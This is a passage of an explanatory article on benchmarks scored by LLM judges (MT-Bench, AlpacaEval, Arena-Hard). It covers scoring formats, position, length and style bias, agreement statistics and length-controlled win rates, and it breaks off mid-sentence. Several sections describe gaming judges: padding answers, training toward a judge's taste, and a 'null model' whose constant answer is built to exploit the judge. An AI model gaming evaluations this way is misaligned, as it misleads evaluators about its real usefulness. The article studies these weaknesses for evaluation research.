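# Benchmarks scored by LLM judges: general answers, writing and health advice, and the gap between a judge's taste and quality

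## How a language model's preference becomes a benchmark score

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. Often each prompt has one right answer, so a program can check the model's answer against a key. A request for help with a letter to a landlord has no such key, because many different letters would work and a bad one can fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Around 2023, benchmark developers began using a second language model to grade such answers. This model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, either scores a single answer or picks the better of two.

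Most benchmarks still use answer keys. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Before LLM judges, the automatic way to score free text was to count the words an answer shared with a reference answer, as BLEU and ROUGE do. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered these measures ineffective for open-ended questions. An excellent letter, for example, may share almost no phrases with the reference letter.

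People can grade such answers, but slowly. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed 20 graduate-level researchers who compared answers two at a time. One comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when models of clearly different strength had written the answers, and 10.4 minutes when one model had written both. A full run of their test needs 19,500 judgments, which they estimate would take people about 100 days and cost $82,000. An inexpensive model does it in under an hour for less than $7.

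### One evaluation, step by step

Han and Kim (2026) show the whole procedure in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, where five judge models compared answers from nine older models. The prompts were 4,000 real requests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user sends one request to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The Chatbot Arena data already included the answers. Most benchmarks instead send a fixed list of prompts to every model under test and store the answers.

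Han and Kim then gave the judge a prompt containing the user's request, the two answers and the question "Which response better serves the user's request?" The answers were headed "Response A" and "Response B", with no model names. The judge had to justify its choice in at most three sentences and give its verdict (A, B or tie) on the last line. A program read only that line. For any two models, the average of the verdicts gave the win rate of one over the other. To rank all nine models, Han and Kim used the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model the strength that best accounts for its wins and losses against the others. The judging cost about $157.

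That instruction doesn't define what makes one answer serve a request better than another, so the judge model applies a standard it learned in training. The judge's taste is the set of features that regularly raise its rating of an answer, whether or not they make the answer better for the person who asked.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Suppose a user asks, "The leaves on my basil plant are turning yellow. What should I do?" One model replies in two sentences, telling the user to feel the soil, stop watering if it is wet, and check that the pot drains. Another gives the same advice in a full page with headings, but also suggests a brighter windowsill and tells the user to add fertiliser straight away, which would be a mistake if the roots are waterlogged.

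In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. It might pick the longer reply as more complete. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one reply at a time and gives it a number, and it might give both of these replies 8 out of 10. The third format, a rubric, is a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. Criteria that describe faults can carry negative points.

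| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner to check whether the soil is wet | +5 | met | met |
| Mentions drainage | +3 | met | met |
| Suggests more light | +2 | not met | met |
| Recommends fertiliser before the cause is known | −6 | not met | met |
| Points earned, out of 10 | | 8 | 4 |

So the long reply wins, draws or loses depending on the format. The example is contrived, but real judges also give inconsistent results across formats. Feng and colleagues checked how often a judge's pointwise scores implied the same preference as its pairwise verdicts. For the most consistent judge they tested, the two matched on 78% of pairs when the answers differed clearly in quality and on 42% when they were close.

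Pointwise scoring needs only one reading of each answer, but it is coarse. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, the scores tied 59.8% of the time, while the same model declared a tie in 3.9% of cases when it compared the two answers directly. Where the scores tied but reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison picked that answer in 78.5% of cases. Comparing every pair of models takes many more judgments, however, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Many benchmarks avoid this by comparing every model with a single fixed baseline.

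When a judge scores with a rubric, the people who wrote the rubric decide what counts. For the health benchmark HealthBench, those people are physicians. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes one judge that reads the entire rubric and returns a single number from 0 to 100, and another that scores one criterion per call, giving partial credit from 0 to 10, before a program applies the weights. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge passes or fails each of two answers on every criterion and also picks the better answer on each criterion.

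Scoring answers against a rubric can be less accurate than choosing the better of two, even though it sounds more rigorous. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes an experiment in which practising attorneys graded answers written to three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. However, the test favoured pairwise comparison because the weaker answers were worse in every respect. Real answers tend to differ in which issues they address, and a rubric can detect those differences.

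### Working out a win rate

The most common summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to the baseline's. Many judges tend to prefer the answer in a particular position, so the evaluator runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

| Number of prompts | Verdict with new model first | Verdict with new model second | Counts as | Points |
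|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | new model | new model | win | 5 |
| 2 | baseline | baseline | loss | 0 |
| 2 | new model | baseline | tie | 1 |
| 1 | tie | tie | tie | 0.5 |

The win rate is 6.5 out of 10, or 65%. In the third row the judge wrote "A" both times, so it picked the same slot but different answers. Such contradictions count as ties under a rule that Zheng and colleagues proposed, in which a model wins only if the judge prefers its answer in both orders. If the evaluator had run each comparison only once, the win rate would have been 75% with the new model always first and 55% with it always second. Running each comparison once in a random order also requires fewer judgments, but it relies on a large number of comparisons to average out the effect of order. Han and Kim's five judges gave the same result in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs.

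Han and Kim accept that one model beats another only if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. With the ten prompts here, the standard error is about 13 points, so the new model would need a win rate above 75%. With a hundred prompts and the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 4 points, and 65% is enough. Scores also vary between runs because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Lambert's *Lecture 12* reports that scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of this type, had a standard deviation of 1.24 points across repeated runs.

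### The biases by name

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. Style bias is a tendency to favour a manner of presentation, such as headings, bullet points or a confident tone, regardless of content. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, higher than other judges or people do. The definition includes this comparison because a judge may score its own answers higher simply because they are better, as *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, points out.

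### Measuring agreement

Researchers test whether an LLM judge can stand in for human graders by having both grade the same answers and comparing their verdicts. Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the verdicts match. It has to be compared with the rate expected by chance, since two graders who pick at random between two answers will match half the time, or a third of the time if they can also declare a tie.

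Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each label. Two graders who both write "yes" nine times in ten would agree on 82% of cases by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge and the human annotators agreed on 86.7% of yes-or-no labels, with a kappa of 0.71.

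Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and to graded scales, where it counts 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A single alpha for a whole benchmark can mislead. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ratings of commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. On nearly half of the messages, the six human raters were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. For those messages, the median rating is a poor candidate for the right answer, and a judge that gives a different rating may be reasonable.

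Macro F1 suits verdicts such as "met" and "not met" when one of them is rare. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's uses of the label that were correct) with recall (the share of true cases the judge found). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores. If people mark 90% of criteria as met, a judge that marks every criterion as met agrees with them 90% of the time. Its F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.47.

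The remaining measure, rank correlation, compares leaderboards. One form of it, Kendall's tau, is the number of model pairs that two leaderboards rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine models make 36 pairs. If two leaderboards disagree on two of those pairs, tau is (34 − 2)/36, or 0.89. If they disagree on 15, it is 0.17.

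In Han and Kim's study, the judges' individual verdicts agreed with human voters much less than the better model rankings did, with kappa between 0.05 and 0.30. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the kappa of 0.30, yet its ranking of the nine models matched the human ranking with a tau of 0.89. This is possible because a ranking pools many verdicts, and errors that fall at random across models largely cancel over hundreds of prompts. Adding prompts does not remove errors that always favour the same model. *JuStRank* (2025) criticises testing judges on single answers alone because such tests overlook a judge's bias towards particular systems.

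A ranking's accuracy also depends on which comparisons the judge gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that erred on pairs of nearly equal quality still recovered a good ranking, but judges that erred on pairs far apart in quality did not. The top systems on real leaderboards are close in quality, and *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that automatic rankings deteriorate sharply among them.

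A judge that produces a good ranking can still be poor at choosing between two answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, the judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, largely because both were low on some prompts and high on others. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. When the judge was used to pick the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved.

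### Benefit, human preference and judge preference

All these measures compare a judge's verdicts with people's, which are themselves a stand-in for how much a text benefits its reader. In one of Brocai and Becker's data sets, teachers saw two school texts at a time and picked the one they thought students would find easier to understand. Language models then made the same choices, and the best of them ranked 200 texts much as the teachers did (a rank correlation of 0.83). But a school choosing a textbook wants to know whether its students will understand it, and the correlation measures only agreement with teachers, because no students were tested.

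The same gap exists for chat answers. People who vote on a reply about a blood test usually cannot tell whether it is correct, so they vote on whether it sounds informed, covers the topic and is pleasant to read. Han and Kim therefore treat Arena votes as a record of preference, not correctness. Two of their larger judges agreed with the voters less than two cheap ones did, possibly because they gave more weight to correctness and less to presentation. The study did not test this, but if it is true, the two larger judges were better despite agreeing less with the voters.

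An LLM judge scores an answer from its text alone. Good answers are often long, well organized and confident, so a judge that rewards these features will be right much of the time. But if a developer trains a model to produce them without the substance, deliberately or not, the model's score rises while its answers become no more useful to the people asking.

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures, and 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic requirements. Different measures of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from measures of other things (discriminant validity).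 A writing score should therefore rise and fall with other evidence of good writing, and should not rise merely because the text is longer. Agreement with a second LLM judge is weak evidence of convergent validity, since two judges with the same taste will agree whether or not the writing is good.

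## MT-Bench and AlpacaEval: judging general chat answers

In early 2023 several groups turned LLaMA, an openly available model that could only continue a text, into chat assistants by training it further on conversations. The usual benchmarks hardly showed the difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0. Vicuna-13B, the assistant Zheng and colleagues made from it, scored 52.1, although people liked Vicuna's answers far better. The group built MT-Bench to measure this improvement. In the same year Stanford researchers built AlpacaEval, which gives a model simpler requests and compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline.

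### How MT-Bench produces a score

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. In one question, the model must first write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

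GPT-4 judges each answer by writing a short explanation and then giving a pointwise score from 1 to 10. A model's MT-Bench score is the average over the 160 turns. The judge's instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail without weights, so one number covers all six. Zheng and colleagues also wrote a pairwise version of the instructions, which tells the judge to disregard length. The pointwise version lacks this warning and names level of detail as a merit.

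LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) introduced the benchmark to the public in June and listed MT-Bench scores beside MMLU scores and ratings from Arena votes. GPT-4 led with 8.99, which left a stronger model about one point to gain, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. MT-Bench separated LLaMA-13B (2.61) from Vicuna-13B (6.39), which MMLU had placed close together.

An experiment in the same paper suggests a reason for that gap. Zheng and colleagues trained the smaller LLaMA-7B on only 3,000 conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 while its MMLU score rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full collection, which had 77 times as much text, raised MMLU to 47.1 but MT-Bench only to 6.00. They concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 rates highly. They had also picked the 3,000 from conversations in which GPT-4 was the assistant,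 so the model was learning to write like GPT-4, which would later judge it. Some of the MT-Bench gain was surely real, since a model that answers the question is more useful than one that rambles, but it was not a jump in knowledge.

### The comparison with human voters

To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected answers to all 80 questions from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. They paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of these answers, which produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in each order. The rates of agreement on first-turn answers were as follows.

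| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

On second turns the figures were nearly the same (85% and 82% without ties, 66% and 67% with them). These results are the basis for the paper's main claim that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

The claim is correct as stated, but the 85% leaves out every comparison in which either side declared a tie, and every one in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. These exclusions remove over a third of the first-turn votes. The comparison between the two columns also favours GPT-4, as an appendix to the paper explains. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three voters. It is fairer to compare GPT-4 with a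 judge that always sides with the majority, which would have matched individual voters about 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% is close to the 90% ceiling, but its 66% with ties is well below the 81% ceiling.

The choice of models also raised the agreement rate. GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly 100% of untied votes when the two models were far apart in strength, but on about 70% when they were close, as they are for anyone choosing between two good models. These figures are for pairwise comparisons, while MT-Bench reports pointwise scores. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's pointwise scores into preferences, agreement was still 85% excluding ties but fell to 60% including them, because the scores tied more often.

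When a voter and GPT-4 disagreed, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things the voters had missed, or a well-written argument may have persuaded them of a wrong verdict. The researchers had no way to tell these cases apart.

### What its developers found wrong with the judge

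Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, producing pairs of nearly equal quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. Verdicts were most consistent in mathematics and coding (86%) and much less so in writing (42%) and the humanities (36%). Order therefore mattered most on open-ended questions, where people need an LLM judge. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers left them out of the standard prompt because the examples quadrupled the cost and might have introduced new biases.

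The MT-Bench paper tested for length bias with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. It put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, making the answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. GPT-4's result may not carry over to ordinary use, because a list that appears twice is easy to spot, and ordinary long answers are long for other reasons, such as extra examples and caveats.

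Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to determine whether LLM judges favor their own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher with GPT-4 as judge than with human judges, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher with itself as judge, but GPT-3.5 showed no such effect. Later studies tested for self-preference on the same questions with newer judges.

They also found that GPT-4 could be misled by the answers it was judging, a weakness that has little to do with taste. It could solve a simple sum about book prices when asked directly (the answer is $280), but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295 and copied the wrong total into its own working. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then pasting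 that solution into the judging prompt, reduced them to 3. This fix works only for questions that have a right answer.

### AlpacaEval's win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, another assistant built on LLaMA. The judge compares the new model's answer with a stored answer from a baseline model, in random order. In the first version, the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the judge was GPT-4. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both. It also uses the probability the judge assigns to each answer, so a narrow preference adds less to the win rate than a clear one.

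A model's win rate depends on the baseline it is compared with. GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons against text-davinci-003 but 23.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so a preference for its own answers would lower every other model's score. The ranking of those models would not change if their scores all fell equally. But according to AlpacaEval's documentation, GPT-4 may favour models trained on its outputs, which would rank them too high.

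The developers had four people judge each of about 650 prompts. The first version's GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority view 69.2% of the time, while a single person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that picks the longer answer, regardless of content, agreed with the majority on 62.2% of prompts. Random guessing would agree on 50%, so the rule's improvement over chance was nearly two-thirds of GPT-4's. The rule was poor at ranking models. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4, though only nine models went into that calculation.

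When two answers clearly differed in length, people preferred the longer one 64% of the time and GPT-4 did so 68% of the time. Because these rates were so close, AlpacaEval's developers at first saw no need to correct for length. AlpacaEval then became a public leaderboard. A run took a few minutes and cost less than $10, and model developers could raise a model's score just by making it write longer answers.

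### Taking length out of the win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed a correction that became the benchmark's default. It estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. The judge's verdicts stay as they are, and a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, splits the preference into three parts:

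P(judge prefers the model) = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(d ÷ s) + ψ · γ )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, positive numbers give more and negative numbers less. The first term, θ, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the second, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length sways the verdict for this model. Because tanh flattens out, the first few extra paragraphs count for much more than the tenth. In the third term, γ is how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ is how much the model's results depend on that difficulty. A baseline that is weak at coding, for instance, loses more often on coding prompts, and without this term such differences would make the other estimates less precise.

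Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for every prompt using all the models on the leaderboard together. They keep those values fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ for one model at a time, so adding a new model never changes the scores of earlier ones. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set d to zero, which removes the length term because tanh(0) is 0. They then average logistic(θ + ψ · γ) over the 805 prompts and multiply by 100.

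For example, an invented model might have θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, on a prompt where γ is 0. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The sum is then 0.36, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the model was favored only because its answer was longer.

The corrected number still behaves like a win rate. A baseline compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 60% into 40%. Dividing the score by answer length, a simpler correction others had proposed, doesn't generally preserve these properties.

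Dubois and colleagues tested how easily length could change the scores by running several models three times: once as normal, once with an instruction to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and once with an instruction to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | uncorrected | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
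| | length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | uncorrected | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| | length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | uncorrected | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| | length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | uncorrected | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| | length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

So one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate by 41 points. Length control reduced that range to about 10 points, and for Mixtral it removed nearly all of the effect. For Claude 2.1 the range only shrank from 15 points to 12. Part of the remaining difference may be a real difference in quality, because a model trying to be brief can leave out something the user needed.

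The correction also rearranged the leaderboard. GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models with long answers fell eight places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had tuned them to the judge's preference for length. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but with so few models the improvement falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that the Arena is an imperfect target.

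### When length is a merit

Length control treats the whole fitted effect of length as bias. That is reasonable for padding, but suppose a user asks for a week of meals, and one model plans all seven days while the baseline plans three. The model's answer is longer because it does more of what the user wanted. If a model's longer answers tend to be more complete, the regression will attribute part of their advantage to length, and setting d to zero will remove that part. The formula also has only one φ per model, so length counts the same for a meal plan as for a question that needs one word.

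Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the same confusion in the opposite direction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except on prompts where it had clearly beaten the baseline at a similar length. This made most of the answers useless, and the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A plain version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave a win rate of 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes losses first to the model's weakness and then to length. This lowered the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one. The verdicts alone aren't enough to distinguish a good short answer that the judge undervalued from an answer that is bad because it is short.

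A related problem arises when a model's answers are almost always much longer than the baseline's. Few comparisons are then at equal length, so the corrected score depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English prompts and did not try to remove the judge's other biases. But they noted that the same regression could include other features, such as lists, and style control later extended the idea to formatting.

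A length-controlled win rate therefore estimates how often a model would win if both models' answers were the same length. Users get answers at the model's actual length, so someone choosing a model may also want to look at its raw win rate and average answer length.

### Which properties people and judges reward

Length is only one part of a judge's taste. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to list and measure the others. They took 5,240 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, covering ten kinds of request plus a group of unsafe ones, and defined 29 possible properties of an answer. These include matters of style, such as being funny, polite or well formatted, and matters of content, such as meeting the user's stated constraints, admitting limits or containing severe errors.

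GPT-4 Turbo rated most of the properties from 0 to 3 and counted errors by severity, while a program counted words. For each pair of answers, every property became +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if it had less and 0 if the two were equal. A logistic regression, fitted separately for the human voters and for each of 32 language models, then predicted the preferred answer from these 29 numbers. Each weight translates into the chance that an answer wins if it is better on that one property and equal on the rest, so 50% means the judge is indifferent to that property. In most cases, the regressions predicted about 80% of preferences correctly. These are the averages for errors.

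| Better only in having fewer | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Voters also marked answers down for admitting limits and favoured answers that supported the user's stated opinion. GPT-4 Turbo gave more weight to clarity and to correcting users' mistakes. In requests for advice, people most rewarded rich information, length and good formatting, while GPT-4 Turbo put the absence of severe errors first. Han and Kim's two larger judges may have disagreed with voters for the same reason. Correcting such a judge to agree more with voters might make it worse.

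However, GPT-4 Turbo both identified the errors and served as the judge. It would penalise the errors it could detect, while voters may have missed them or disagreed that they were errors. Four of the authors checked a sample of its error reports and agreed with 85.1% of them, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Li and colleagues then used the results to try to shift benchmark scores. They instructed models to show either the three properties that a judge favored most for each kind of request or the three it favored least. They ran AlpacaEval 2.0 and the first turns of MT-Bench with two judges.

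| Model | Instruction | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-3.5 Turbo judging | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo judging | MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo judging | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | none | 50.0 | 50.0 | 8.49 | 8.80 |
| | most liked | 81.9 | 50.8 | 8.86 | 8.88 |
| | least liked | 52.0 | 22.1 | 8.23 | 8.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 13.7 | 9.2 | 8.15 | 7.63 |
| | most liked | 42.5 | 11.9 | 8.28 | 7.73 |
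| | least liked | 13.0 | 6.1 | 7.56 | 7.13 |

With the weaker judge, an instruction alone added 32 points to GPT-4 Turbo's win rate. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the benchmark's actual setting, the same approach added less than 3 points for any of the four models tested, and one model's win rate fell slightly. Lowering the score was much easier than raising it. When two of the authors judged 80 of the prompts, the instructions to show well-liked properties raised win rates by at most 3.75 points, which is three prompts.

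Training had a somewhat larger effect on the stronger judge's MT-Bench scores. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, towards GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, using about 4,000 pairs of answers labelled by the regression rather than the judge. Its MT-Bench score rose from 3.90 to 4.61, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 3.1% to 4.1%. Training it against those preferences lowered the scores to 2.88 and 2.0%.

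Not all of this is necessarily cheating. The properties GPT-4 Turbo favours most include freedom from severe errors and respect for the user's constraints, and a model that improves on those has become better. The experiment shows that a developer who knows the judge's preferences can target them, and that nobody can tell from the score which of the preferred properties improved.

### The constant answer

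In the most extreme case, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024) tested a "null model", which ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. The text was designed to exploit the judge and was unrelated to any of the questions. The null model got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench, above GPT-4's 8.99 at launch.

Length control offered no protection, because the answer did not win by being long. Studies found that the judge agrees well with people on ordinary answers, but they included nothing like the null model's answer, so that agreement doesn't help here. A person who read a few of the outputs would notice the problem at once, so the result casts little doubt on scores whose answers are public and look normal. But the paper also warns that a developer could use a language model to write subtler answers of this kind,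 which a quick look might miss.

### The two benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Neither benchmark is now much used to compare the strongest models. Lambert assigns both to a "chat era" of 2022–23, after which developers turned to harder tests of mathematics and coding and then to long professional tasks. AlpacaEval's official leaderboard, where the null model ranks first, has not changed since December 27, 2024, and lists none of the leading models of 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu.

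Researchers still use both to compare methods of training small models. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0*, a page of published results, lists January 2026 results in which a method called GANPO raises the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 48.3% to 50.5%. This is a more sensible use than ranking unrelated assistants, because the two versions start from the same model and their answers are almost equally long. But the gain is only 2.2 points. If scores vary between runs as much as Lambert measured for a later version of AlpacaEval (a standard deviation of 1.24 points), two runs of an unchanged model would differ by at least 2.2 points about one time in five.

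Such comparisons also need the same judge, and OpenAI is retiring the original ones. Its *Deprecations* page lists March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 Turbo version that served as AlpacaEval 2.0's judge and baseline. The same date applied to gpt-4-0314, which produced the sample verdicts in the MT-Bench paper, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 followed on October 23, according to a *Deprecation notice* on the company's forum. The baseline's stored answers are still available, so anyone can run AlpacaEval with another judge. But the new win rate will reflect that judge's taste, so a fair comparison with an older model requires the new judge to evaluate the older model's answers too.

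## Arena-Hard: hard prompts, style control and a small model trained to please judges

It was hard to tell good models apart with MT-Bench's 80 questions, and AlpacaEval's prompts were mostly simple. In 2024 members of the Chatbot Arena team released Arena-Hard, which, like AlpacaEval, compares models with a fixed baseline, but uses difficult requests from real users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark and BenchBuilder, the automatic procedure that selects its prompts.

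### Selecting the prompts

Many Chatbot Arena prompts don't help rank strong models, because such models all handle a greeting or an easy factual question equally well. Li, Chiang and colleagues used a program to sort about 200,000 Arena prompts into some 4,000 topics. A language model then checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A request to speed up a slow database query, with the query and table sizes attached, has most of these qualities, while "Tell me a joke" has at most one. The researchers dropped the topics whose prompts scored poorly and drew two prompts from each of 250 others, for a total of 500.

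The team can repeat the procedure whenever newer prompts come in, because nobody has to write or pick questions. But the seven qualities favour technical work, so a high score is better evidence of skill at programming and similar tasks than at everyday chat.

Version 1 used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and the first release of GPT-4 as the baseline, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of the project's documentation. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt before comparing the other two, which should make it less likely to be misled by a wrong answer. It then chooses one of five verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse", and repeats the comparison with the answers swapped. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a data set of these judgments for 72 models, scores them from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. A model that is slightly better in one order (0.75) and tied in the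 other (0.5) gets 0.625 for that prompt. OpenAI's o1-mini has the highest average, 0.791. Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B has 0.715 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.714, so close that another 500 prompts could easily reverse their order.

### Separability and agreement with people

Li, Chiang and colleagues use separability to measure how often a benchmark can tell two models apart with some confidence. It is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. To find each model's interval, they draw a new set of prompts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recompute the model's score. They do this many times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

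Suppose three models have intervals of 57–63, 64–68 and 65–69. The lowest interval doesn't overlap either of the others, but those two overlap each other, so separability is two pairs out of three, or 67%. In the paper's comparison, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs and MT-Bench separated 22.6%.

High separability only means the scores are steady. A program that always picked the longer answer would separate models well if their usual lengths differed. So the researchers also compare the benchmark's ranking with the ranking from human votes in the Arena. A pair of models counts +1 if both rankings separate them with confidence and in the same order, −1 if both separate them with confidence but in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate them with confidence. The agreement score is the average over all pairs. With eight pairs in the same order, one in the opposite order and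 one unclear, the score is (8 − 1)/10, or 0.7. This is stricter than an ordinary rank correlation, which gives a benchmark credit for ordering two models correctly by luck.

Li, Chiang and colleagues report 98.6% agreement with the Arena's rankings, at $20 per model. This is strong evidence that Arena-Hard predicted which 2024 models Arena voters would prefer. But voters reward presentation as well as substance, and a judge with the same bias would agree with them more. The figure also comes from models that existed when the researchers built the test, before developers had a reason to train for it.

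### Style control

LMSYS (2024), the organisation that then ran the Arena, addressed the presentation problem in the human votes that August. Its method, style control, adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking: answer length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. For two models A and B,

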